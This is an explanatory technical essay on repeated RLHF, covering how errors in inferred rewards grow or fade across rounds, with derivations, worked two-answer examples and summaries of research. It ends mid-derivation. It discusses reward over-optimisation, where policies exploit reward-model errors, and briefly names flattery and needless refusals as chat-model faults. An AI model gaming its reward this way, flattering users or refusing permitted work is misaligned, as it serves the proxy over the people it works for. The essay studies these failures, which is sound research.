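# Repeated reward inference and policy optimisation: when errors compound and when they wash out

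## The loop, and what it means for an error to grow or fade

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as being helpful. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Developers often repeat the procedure, inferring a new score from the improved model or from fresh judgements of its answers and then optimising again. The score is never exactly right, so every pass after the first starts with a model that an imperfect score has already shaped. Over many passes the errors may grow or fade, depending on the kind of error and on what information each pass takes in from outside the loop.

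A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, which gives every possible response to a prompt a probability. This distribution is the *policy*. A *reward* is a function that assigns a number to each response to a prompt. The *target reward* is the one the designers want optimised, but nobody observes it directly, so training uses an estimate of it, the *inferred reward*. A *round* is one inference of a reward followed by one optimisation of the policy against that reward.

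Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this inference always needs a model of how behaviour relates to reward. Whether RLHF belongs to this field is partly a matter of taste. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, include it. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, grants that the high-level problem is the same but finds the practice so different that people often treat the two as separate subjects. For tracing errors, the similarity matters more than the differences, because both infer a reward from choices by assuming something about how those choices were made.

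For comparisons, the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If A and B are two answers to the same prompt, with rewards r(A) and r(B), then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the reward means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

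Then comes the optimisation. Without a restraint it would put all the probability on whichever response scores highest, so designers charge the policy for moving away from a *reference model*, π₀, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. They maximise

(average reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution has moved (zero means not at all), and β sets the price per nat. This problem has an exact solution, and Lambert's derivation of it is short. Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Now let Z(x) be the sum, over all responses y to the prompt x, of π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). With that constant in hand, the quantity to minimise is a KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on log Z(x), and a KL divergence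 is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is that particular distribution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Real training only approaches this through many small steps, but the formula shows that an error in the reward is divided by β and then exponentiated.

### One round with two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, which the reference model gives equally often, and the target reward for A is 1 higher than for B. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model would choose A about 73 times in 100. The designers collect 100 comparisons and, by chance, A wins 80. A's fitted lead over B is the logarithm of the odds, ln(80/20) = 1.39, which is 0.39 too high.

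Optimising with β = 0.5 makes the odds of A exp(1.39/0.5), or 16 to 1, so the policy gives A 94% of the time. Under the target reward, the odds would have been 7.4 to 1, or 88%. The policy has moved 0.47 nats from the reference model, when it should have moved 0.33.

That is hardly alarming. The interesting thing is what a second round does with the 0.39, and this depends on where the second round gets its evidence. In a *closed loop*, each new reward comes only from the current or earlier models. If the designers read the reward back out of the optimised policy, by running the formula in reverse, they get 0.5 × ln 16 = 1.39 again, error included. In an *open loop*, each round also uses evidence from outside the models, such as new human comparisons. Suppose another 100 comparisons come in with a more typical 73 wins for A. Pooled with the old ones they make 153 wins in 200 and a fitted lead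 of 1.18, and more than half of the error has gone. (Control engineers use the two terms almost the other way round: their closed loop is the one with feedback.)

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write the open loop as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Each round samples two responses per prompt from the latest policy, collects a preference for each pair, fits a reward model to some combination of the old and new preferences, picks starting weights for the policy, and optimises it. In their experiments, a large fixed reward model provides the preferences in place of human judges. It still counts as outside evidence because the loop does not change it.

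### Four ways for the reward to be wrong

The error in the example was *sampling noise*, because the 100 comparisons were an unlucky draw. Such noise has no systematic direction and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The win rate is uncertain by about 4.4 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 0.44 with 10,000.

Error from *misspecification* does not shrink like that. Misspecification means that the inference rests on a false assumption, so more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. Suppose one label in ten is a random click. A's long-run share of wins drops from 73.1% to 70.8%, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a lead of 0.89, and a million further labels only bring the estimate closer to 0.89. The error here is modest, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*,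 conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They analyse rewards inferred from a demonstrator's behaviour, so applying their conclusion to pairwise comparisons takes some caution.

*Reward ambiguity* means that more than one reward can fit the data, even when every assumption is true and the data are unlimited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including comparisons. The simplest case is the constant that drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula. It also drops out of the optimal policy, because Z(x) absorbs it, so the ambiguity is harmless there. It matters when someone uses the same reward to compare answers to different prompts, since each prompt can have its own arbitrary constant. Agents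 that act over many steps leave more room for ambiguity. For instance, *potential shaping* adds bonuses for reaching certain states and later takes them back. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if an agent's choices are noisy in the standard way, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by a reshuffling of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keeps its average the same.

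The last source is *scoring responses unlike those behind the reward*. Optimisation itself brings this one about, because it shifts the policy towards responses that the annotators rarely or never saw. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) the resulting difference in predictive quality goes by the name of reward-model generalisation gap. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a ceiling on the harm. If ε is the reward's root-mean-square error on its own training data, the error in the policy's average reward is at most

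ε × √(1 + χ²)

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is large when the policy often gives responses that were rare in that data. (The bound says nothing about responses that the data could never have contained.)

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the inferred reward is perfect except on one odd response, which makes up a thousandth of the training data and scores 0.63 too high. Then ε is 0.02, which would look excellent on any held-out test. A policy that learns to give only the odd response has a multiplier of √1000, about 32, so its average reward is wrong by the full 0.63.

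*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on training reasoning models, describes something like this in practice. Prompts from outside the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, though larger reward models handled them better. The reward model was poor at scoring mathematics answers, and leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF stage lowered the score on AIME25, a competition mathematics benchmark, by 2%.

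Each source of error needs a different remedy. More comparisons of the same kind fix only noise. Misspecification needs a more accurate model of the annotators, ambiguity needs a different kind of evidence, and unfamiliar responses need judgements of those responses. Telling the sources apart in a finished model is much harder. A reward that favours long answers may reflect annotators who like length, or it may be extrapolating a pattern that held among the short answers they saw. Lambert treats it as an open research question which training errors cause the familiar faults of chat models, such as flattery and needless refusals.

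### Three things called compounding

People say that errors "compound" about three different processes, and the mathematics of one does not carry over to another.

Errors can compound from token to token within a single response, even though the policy stays fixed. When a model trained by imitation picks a wrong token, it has to continue a text unlike those it was trained on, which makes another error more likely. Sun and van der Schaar set out the classic result, which Ross and colleagues proved in 2011. If the model errs at a rate ε on the expert's texts, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε. If it trains instead on its own texts, with an expert supplying the right next step, the growth is only Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring a constant factor, that is 10 mistakes against 0.1.

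Compounding can also happen within a single optimisation run, where the usual name for it is *over-optimisation*: the inferred reward goes on rising while the target reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the target reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and from these they trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against them. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and u and v for fitted constants that differ between the methods, the curves were

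best-of-n: gold reward = d(u − v d)
reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(u − v log d)

Best-of-n means sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest inferred reward. Its curve peaks at d = u/2v and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

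They link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the inferred reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high score would then partly select for noise that happens to be high, and if the noise and the gold reward had equal variance, half of the apparent gain would be real. But the gold reward would never go down. Such noise makes progress slower than it looks, and they take u to reflect this effect. They mainly attribute the fall in gold reward, and with it v, to responses that have drifted out of the reward model's training data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

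The study used GPT-3-era models, and later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended it to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model to exploit. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted the results of these methods, with GPT-4-judged win rates replacing the gold score.

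Gao and colleagues could not pin down the effect of the amount of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a formula for it in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their model assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. In it, the gain in target reward grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats. The researchers tested the dependence on data with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The square root of the logarithm accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. It fit much better than a straight line or a plain square root, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward model.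 The trend also held when Bradley–Terry noise changed a third of the labels.

The remaining sense is compounding across rounds, where the error left by one round of inference and optimisation affects the error in the next. Over-optimisation may happen in every round without getting worse from one round to the next, and a small bias could build up over the series even if each run stops well before over-optimisation begins.

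### The error from one round to the next

A one-line model is enough to separate the cases. Let the error be the gap between the inferred and the target reward on some fixed question, such as A's lead over B. Then

next error = a × current error + b + noise

Each round multiplies the previous round's error by the *amplification factor* a. It also adds a new error b, which has the same direction every round, and fresh noise that averages zero.

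Start from no error at all, set b to 0.1 and leave out the noise:

| Error after | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 rounds | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 rounds | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 rounds | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.60 |

The three loops have the same error after one round and similar errors after two. When a is below one, the error settles at b/(1 − a), here 0.2. It does not go to zero because each round adds another 0.1, and it would fade completely only if the rounds stopped adding error. When a = 1, all the existing error carries over, so the total grows by the same amount each round. When a is above one, the error grows exponentially, even if b is zero, provided there is some error to begin with.

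Whether random errors average out also depends on a. If each round adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the accumulated error after ten rounds is about 0.12 for a = 0.5, 0.32 for a = 1 and 0.92 for a = 1.2.

The two-answer example includes several values of a. Reading the reward back out of the policy preserved the whole error, so a was 1. If the designers had used only the second batch of comparisons, a would have been 0, and the only error would have been that batch's own noise. Pooling the two batches made a roughly one half. Even a mismatched β can push a above one. If training used β = 0.5 but whoever read the reward back assumed 0.6, every round would multiply A's lead, and the error with it, by 1.2.

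The four sources correspond roughly to the terms of the loop. Sampling noise is the noise term. Misspecification typically contributes to b, because the same false assumption pushes the error in the same direction every time, although the mistaken β shows that it can also raise a. Ambiguity leaves a at 1 for any part of the reward that the evidence cannot determine, because nothing corrects errors there. Unfamiliar responses tend to raise a, because a larger error can move the policy further from the data, where the next error may be even larger.

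This model leaves a good deal out. A real reward is wrong about many things at once, and one error may fade while another grows. Growth also has to stop eventually, if only because a policy cannot give a response more than 100% of the time. Most importantly, a and b can change between rounds, as pooling shows even in the toy case. When a third batch joins the first two, the old error keeps two thirds of its weight rather than half. As the archive grows, a approaches one and each new batch adds less noise. When Gao and colleagues extended their curves to repeated rounds with fresh data, they similarly assumed that u and v stay the same, and they listed checking this as future work. Wolf and colleagues later dropped the assumption and measured the rounds directly.

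## Inferring a reward from a trained model

In the two-answer example, the reward was easy to recover from the policy because the designers knew β, the reference model and both probabilities exactly. An outsider studying a real language model may have only its answers. Even the developers, who can see every probability, can't be sure that training reached the optimum. Methods for inferring a reward therefore differ in the evidence they need and in what they assume about how it was produced.

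### From the model's answers

Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning needs only text. It describes each answer y by a list of numbers φ(y), called its features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(y) = w · φ(y)

Let μ(π) be the average features of answers from a policy π, and μ_E the average for the trained model, which the method treats as an expert. Among all weights w of length at most 1, it picks those that maximise

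the smallest value, over the comparison policies π, of w · (μ_E − μ(π))

The reward should make the trained model outscore even the best comparison policy by as much as possible. The full algorithm then finds a policy that does well under the new reward, adds it to the comparison policies and repeats the process. It stops when the newest policy scores nearly as well as the expert.

Suppose that before training, 45% of a model's answers contained an insult and 20% contained an apology, and that after training the figures were 5% and 60%. The differences are −0.4 and +0.4, so the widest margin comes from weights of about −0.71 and +0.71. An apology therefore raises the inferred reward by as much as an insult lowers it. But the training may have rewarded apologies, or it may have only penalised insults and made apologies more common by making the model more polite, and these averages are consistent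 with either explanation.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried the approach on two small language models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, named for their parameter counts. They trained both models against a toxicity classifier, so that less toxic text earned a higher reward, and then tried to recover that reward. Their version works on pairs of texts, one toxic and one non-toxic. The features are the model's internal numbers after it has processed a text (the hidden representation), and a single linear layer computes a score from them. If x is the non-toxic text's score minus the toxic text's score, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a pair in the wrong order counts double. The main experiments used multipliers of 5 and 10 instead of 2.

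In principle, the non-toxic texts come from the trained model and the toxic ones from its predecessor. The headline results instead use labelled comments from Jigsaw, a public toxicity dataset, as a stand-in for perfect demonstrations, with 1,500 to fit the reward and 500 to test it. This weakens the results as evidence that one can recover a hidden reward, because a linear layer could learn to spot toxic comments from such labels even if the reinforcement learning had never happened.

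The headline accuracies are 84% for the 70M model and 89% for the 410M model. On the 500 test comments, the 70M model's reward correctly classified 99% of the non-toxic comments but only half of the toxic ones. The 410M model's reward correctly classified 74% of the non-toxic comments and 95% of the toxic ones. These rates would give accuracies of about 75% and 85% on a balanced test set. The 410M reward was about as accurate as the original classifier, but it disagreed with the classifier on 28% of the comments and was right in about half of those cases.

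Joselowitz and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the models on the recovered rewards. They measured how often the new models continued a prompt with toxic text:

| Toxic continuations | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| After training on the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| After training on the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| After training on a reward recovered from a failed run | 16.5% | 23.6% |

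For the small model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original. It did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the variation between the 15 random seeds. The larger model is a poor test, because even the original reward hardly reduced its toxicity.

The last row matters most for repeated training. In the failed run, reinforcement learning had barely changed the model's toxicity, so the "before" and "after" texts were almost equally toxic. The reward recovered for the 70M model classed every comment as non-toxic, and a model trained on that reward became more toxic than it was before training. When one round of training changes the model very little, the next round can therefore have poor evidence from which to infer a reward.

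Resistance to noise did not distinguish the good rewards from the bad ones. Under random noise, the good 70M reward kept its accuracy up to a standard deviation of 0.005 and lost some by 0.01, while the good 410M reward stayed accurate at much higher levels. But the rewards from the failed runs were also insensitive to noise, because their scores were so large (around 410 for the small model).

### From its probabilities

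Someone who can see the probabilities of both the trained model and the reference model can do better. Solving the optimal-policy formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) exploits this. It puts the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward and adjusts the policy until the formula fits the recorded choices. Afterwards, the policy itself supplies an *implicit reward*:

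β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The implicit reward measures how much training changed an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. With β = 0.5, an answer that went from 1% to 4% has an implicit reward of 0.69, while one that went from 40% to 60% has only 0.20. The formula gives a value for any pair of models, but that value is the reward the model was optimised for only if training reached the exact optimum and β and the reference model are the ones used in training.

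The implicit reward also splits into one term per token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) examined whether these terms make sense by planting two mistakes in a summary of a post about a job interview: a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000, and a promotion to management. The per-token rewards of a DPO-trained model singled out the wrong words and were mostly unchanged elsewhere, although the model had learned only from judgements of whole summaries. The researchers acknowledge that this is more an illustration than a measurement.

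Only the differences in implicit reward between answers carry information about preferences, so the reward's overall level means little. Averaged over the reference model's answers, the implicit reward equals −β × KL(π₀ ‖ π), which can't be positive. Developers often first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, in which case the average implicit reward of those answers has to fall during DPO.

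*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy of implicit rewards with that of ordinary reward models, which put a linear layer on top of the hidden representation. Both kinds were trained with the same data and loss, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to a reliance on particular tokens, because raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it. In a loop, the inferred reward can therefore be wrong on unfamiliar responses even when the policy has only changed its phrasing.

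They also tested a popular explanation, that implicit rewards perform poorly because the model must learn to generate good answers as well as recognise them. The model had to judge whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to the start. A 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, yet the model never generated a valid route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises that probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the answer gets a high reward but is still almost never generated.

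### From its logits

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, do without the reference model as well. Before each token, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*, and turns these numbers into probabilities. If s is the text so far and a is a possible next token, then

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / (sum of exp(Q(s, b)/α) over all tokens b)

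where Q is the logit and α sets how random the choice is. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total reward to expect from taking action a in situation s and acting well from then on. A *soft* Q-function adds a bonus for randomness, and the best policy under it chooses actions by exactly this formula. So Li and colleagues treat the logits as a soft Q-function and work backwards to the reward, which they call *endogenous* because it comes from inside the model.

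Let V(s) be α times the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. It is the value of the text so far. If s′ is the text with token a added, the reward for that token is what Q promises minus the value still to come:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

Taking logarithms in the formula for π gives α log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When these rewards are added up over a whole response, every intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the last token is zero by definition. All that remains is

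total reward = α log π(y|x) + V(x)

Take α = 1 and a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Let V be 3 for the prompt, 1 after the first token and 0 after the second. The token rewards are ln 0.5 + 3 − 1 = 1.31 and ln 0.2 + 1 − 0 = −0.61, which add up to 0.70. This sum equals ln 0.1 + 3, the log-probability of the whole response plus the value of the prompt.

For two answers to the same prompt, the endogenous reward is higher for whichever the model is more likely to give. The justification is that ordinary next-token training solves the same equation as one established method of inverse reinforcement learning. That method assumes that the people who wrote the training text chose their words, somewhat noisily, to maximise the target reward. This may be roughly true of carefully chosen demonstrations, but it is a bold assumption for web text, since a common misconception would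 receive a higher reward than a fact that few people mention. Li and colleagues themselves warn that optimising this reward could amplify a model's biases.

It nevertheless predicts preferences surprisingly well. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward picks the better of two answers, the endogenous reward of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 70.2%. The best of four purpose-trained reward models scored 70.1%, and other ways of using the same Qwen model as a judge scored between 44% and 65%. The endogenous reward's accuracy was 91% on safety but only 57% on mathematics and 53% on code. On the hard pairs, in which the worse answer has the more polished style, its accuracy was 49.4%, about the same as random guessing.

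The reward also changes with the prompt. With a prompt asking for an academic's judgement, it predicted 77% of preferences on academic questions but only 53% on entertainment questions. With an entertainment prompt, it predicted 72% of the entertainment preferences and 30% of the academic ones. So a model doesn't have a single endogenous reward, and the one extracted depends on the prompt the extractor chooses.

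Li and colleagues then used the reward for training. They optimised a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against its own endogenous reward, which they held fixed:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 49.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.0 | 67.4 |
| Minerva | 12.1 | 22.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.4 | 34.2 |
| Average | 33.0 | 38.8 |

A model seems to have improved without any new information about mathematics, and the optimal-policy formula suggests how. If the reward is α log π₀ and the same π₀ serves as the reference model, the best policy is proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + α/β. This shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. With α = β, for example, a 60–40 split between two answers becomes 69–31. The shift helps wherever the model's most likely answer is better than its typical one. In Li and colleagues' example, the original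 model drifts into nonsense and stray Python code, while the optimised one gives a short, clear solution. Where the most likely answer is wrong, the shift would make the error more frequent.

They also prove two bounds for a single round. Both assume that the training text came from a policy that is optimal for the target reward plus a bonus for randomness. Let H be the length of a response and ε the largest gap between that policy's log-probability and the model's, for any token in any context. Then for any pair of answers, the preference probability that the endogenous reward implies is off by at most αHε/2. The second bound concerns the target reward that a policy loses compared with the ideal one. The loss grows at most as H²ε for the original model and as Hε after exact optimisation, which is the token-by-token compounding from imitation learning and its cure. (They argue that a second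 round would then change nothing.)

The theorem's weak point is its dependence on ε, which can be large. If the ideal policy uses some token once in 1,000 cases and the model uses it only once in a million, ε is at least 6.9. For responses of 100 tokens with α = 1, the first bound is then at least 345, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A lower upper bound on the loss also doesn't show that the loss itself is lower. The benchmark gains are better evidence of a lower loss than the theorem is.

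### One behaviour, many rewards

None of these methods can remove reward ambiguity, which Joselowitz and colleagues found in their own results. Their procedure produced 60 reward models for Pythia 70M, one after each pass of training. Eight of these classified comments about equally well but scored them very differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text.

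Potential shaping shows when such differences matter. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the *discount factor*, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

An example with three states, adapted from Skalse and Abate, makes this concrete. An agent can go straight from the start to the finish for a reward of 1, or take a detour through a middle state, which pays 0 on the first step and 1 on the second. Now give the middle state a potential of 10 and the others none. If γ is 0.9, the detour pays 9 on the first step and −9 on the second. The total values are:

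| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, either reward | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Detour, original reward | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Detour, shaped reward | 0.9 | 1.8 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour, so no amount of observing the agent could distinguish them. At 0.8, an agent with the original reward still goes straight to the finish, but one with the shaped reward takes the detour. If the potential were larger, a smaller change in the discount factor would have the same effect. With a potential of 1,000, lowering the discount factor to 0.899 is enough.

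Language models usually generate a single answer without discounting, so shaping cancels over a complete response. The V terms in the endogenous reward are a potential of this kind. Adding 5 to every logit at one point in a text leaves the policy unchanged but moves 5 units of reward from one token to the next, which is harmless unless someone applies a discount or scores unfinished answers. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining observations from several environments reduces ambiguity about the reward, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recounts. In the example, watching the agent at both discount factors would be enough.

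### From predicting preferences to optimising them

Benchmark accuracy measures how well a reward ranks pairs of existing answers. Before optimising the reward, developers need to know how it ranks policies, including ones nobody has trained yet. Skalse and Abate compare rewards on this basis with a distance called STARC. It removes shaping and other changes that don't affect how policies are ranked, scales both rewards to the same size and compares what is left. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

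A small distance does make optimisation safe. If the inferred reward rates a new policy at least as highly as an old one, the switch can reduce the target reward by at most

U × (distance) × (target reward of the best policy − that of the worst)

where U is a constant. But nobody can calculate the distance without knowing the target reward. One can only ask which assumptions guarantee that it is small.

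Skalse and Abate first studied in 2022 how wrong a method's assumptions about the demonstrator can be when the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly. They assumed unlimited data and a finite number of states and actions, and required the guarantee to hold for every possible reward. A method that assumes the demonstrator chooses with a certain amount of random noise can be wrong about the amount, but nothing else. If the inferred reward only has to give the right best policy, the method works for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A method that assumes perfect choices tolerates no mistake about the demonstrator.

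A wrong β only rescales the reward, which does not change the ranking of policies. Rescaling does change the result of training with a KL penalty, because the policy moves further from its reference model when the reward is larger. The tolerance for a wrong noise level is therefore consistent with the earlier case, in which a mistaken β multiplied errors by 1.2 each round.

Their 2024 results show that if the method assumes a slightly wrong discount factor, or a slightly wrong model of what each action leads to, it cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, however slight the mistake. This matters much more for agents that act in the world over many steps than for a chatbot's single answer, where there is usually no discounting and adding a token has a perfectly predictable effect.

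Their third result, on small errors in the observed policy, is harder to avoid, because anyone who estimates a policy from samples makes such errors. If answer A's reward is 0.01 higher than B's and β is 0.5, the policy gives A 50.5% of the time. With the rewards reversed, it would give A 49.5% of the time. A sample of 1,000 answers can't reliably separate the two cases, and optimising the wrong reward without a KL penalty produces a policy that always gives the worse answer. That policy would lose only 0.01 in reward here, but the two rewards are complete opposites under the distance because it ignores scale. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't restore the guarantee, because shaping terms can make a reward large enough without affecting behaviour.

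All of these are worst-case theorems, so one contrived reward is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate accept that some guarantees might hold if implausible rewards were ruled out. Chan and colleagues tested less contrived cases experimentally in 2021. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they found that false assumptions about the demonstrator could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrank as the assumptions improved.

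Optimisation can also go wrong when the inference makes no false assumptions and the reward fits its data closely. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) study this through *regret*, which is how much less target reward a policy earns than the best possible policy. They prove that if the data distribution gives every action in every state some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions under which a reward with that error still allows high regret. Penalising departures from a reference model does not always remove the problem.

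The odd response from the earlier example, which scored 0.63 too high but left the average error at 0.02, shows why. Suppose its target reward is 0.1 and every other response is worth 0.5, so its inferred reward is 0.73. If the reference model produces it 0.1% of the time, a policy optimised with β = 0.1 produces it 1% of the time. This rises to 9% at β = 0.05 and 99% at β = 0.02, even though the inferred reward and its measured error stay the same.

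Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a real model when they searched for answers with a high implicit reward. They used beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones, and showed that for a DPO-trained policy this amounts to searching for a high reward. On 256 Reddit posts, a search with five beams raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 rated above the human-chosen ones by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and GPT-4 rated them above the human-chosen ones less often, even though it is known to favour long answers.

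## What repetition does when nothing outside the model is consulted

Li and colleagues found that training a model once on its own endogenous reward raised its mathematics scores. They argue that inferring a new reward from the improved model and training on that would achieve nothing. Their argument applies to any closed loop in which inference exactly undoes optimisation.

### Why a second round should change nothing

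The argument has three steps:

1. The first round ends with the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward.
2. The reward inferred from this policy is one for which the policy is already optimal.
3. Optimising the new reward therefore gives the same policy again.

The earlier two-answer example behaves this way. The reward inferred from its policy gave A the same lead of 1.39, so optimising it with the same β of 0.5 and the same reference model gives the same odds of 16 to 1.

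*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) proves a general version for agents that act over many steps. If the inference has no built-in bias towards particular rewards, reinforcement learning on the inferred reward gives a policy that takes every action in every state exactly as often as the original did. With such a bias, the new policy is only close to the original.

The inference can return any reward for which the current policy is the only optimum. This need not be the target reward, or even the reward from the first round. The optimum has to be unique because, when there is no penalty, a reward of zero for every answer makes all policies optimal. Step 2 would then hold, but the next optimisation could produce any policy. A KL penalty solves this by leaving a single best policy.

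The first optimisation doesn't need to be exact either. Suppose that training stopped early, at odds of 8 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. An inference that assumes the policy is optimal gives A a lead of 0.5 × ln 8 = 1.04, and an exact second round produces odds of 8 to 1 again. The inference therefore treats the effect of unfinished training as a weaker preference. These odds happen to be close to the 7.4 to 1 that is optimal under the target reward, but if A's fitted lead had been too small, stopping early would have made the error worse.

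The temperatures used in inference and optimisation must also match. The temperature, α or β in the formulas, sets how random the best policy is. In Li and colleagues' theory, the inference assumes a temperature of α, but the optimisation has no bonus for randomness. If a model gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, its endogenous reward puts A ahead by α × ln 1.5. Optimising this with a randomness bonus of the same α returns the 60–40 split, so even the first round changes nothing. Optimising without the bonus makes the model give A every time, which leaves nothing for a second round to change.

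So the first round's gains depend on a mismatch that the argument against a second round leaves out. The gains in Li and colleagues' experiment, which used a KL penalty with β = 0.01, depend on it too. If α was 1, the exact optimum was the original distribution raised to the 101st power, which turns a 51–49 split into 98–2. Real training stops far short of this, but a second round with the same settings would push the model further in the same direction. Li and colleagues ran only one round, so they did not test this.

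The last requirement is that both steps use the same reference model. When everything matches, every policy, good or bad, is a stable point, and A's lead stays 0.39 too high for ever. This happens whether the error came from an unlucky sample or from annotators who clicked at random, because no later round has data that could correct it.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a similar point about models that learn to reproduce their predecessors. If training is exact, the new model matches its predecessor. Finite samples or imperfect optimisation can make it differ, but nothing ensures that the difference is an improvement.

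### When the temperatures differ

What happens over many rounds depends on which requirement fails. The calculations below apply the optimal-policy formula repeatedly to a prompt with two answers. They assume exact optimisation and are not experimental results.

The quantity to follow is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds of A over B. It is zero when the answers are equally likely and negative when B is likelier. One round of optimisation gives

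new log-odds = log-odds in the reference model + (A's reward − B's reward)/β

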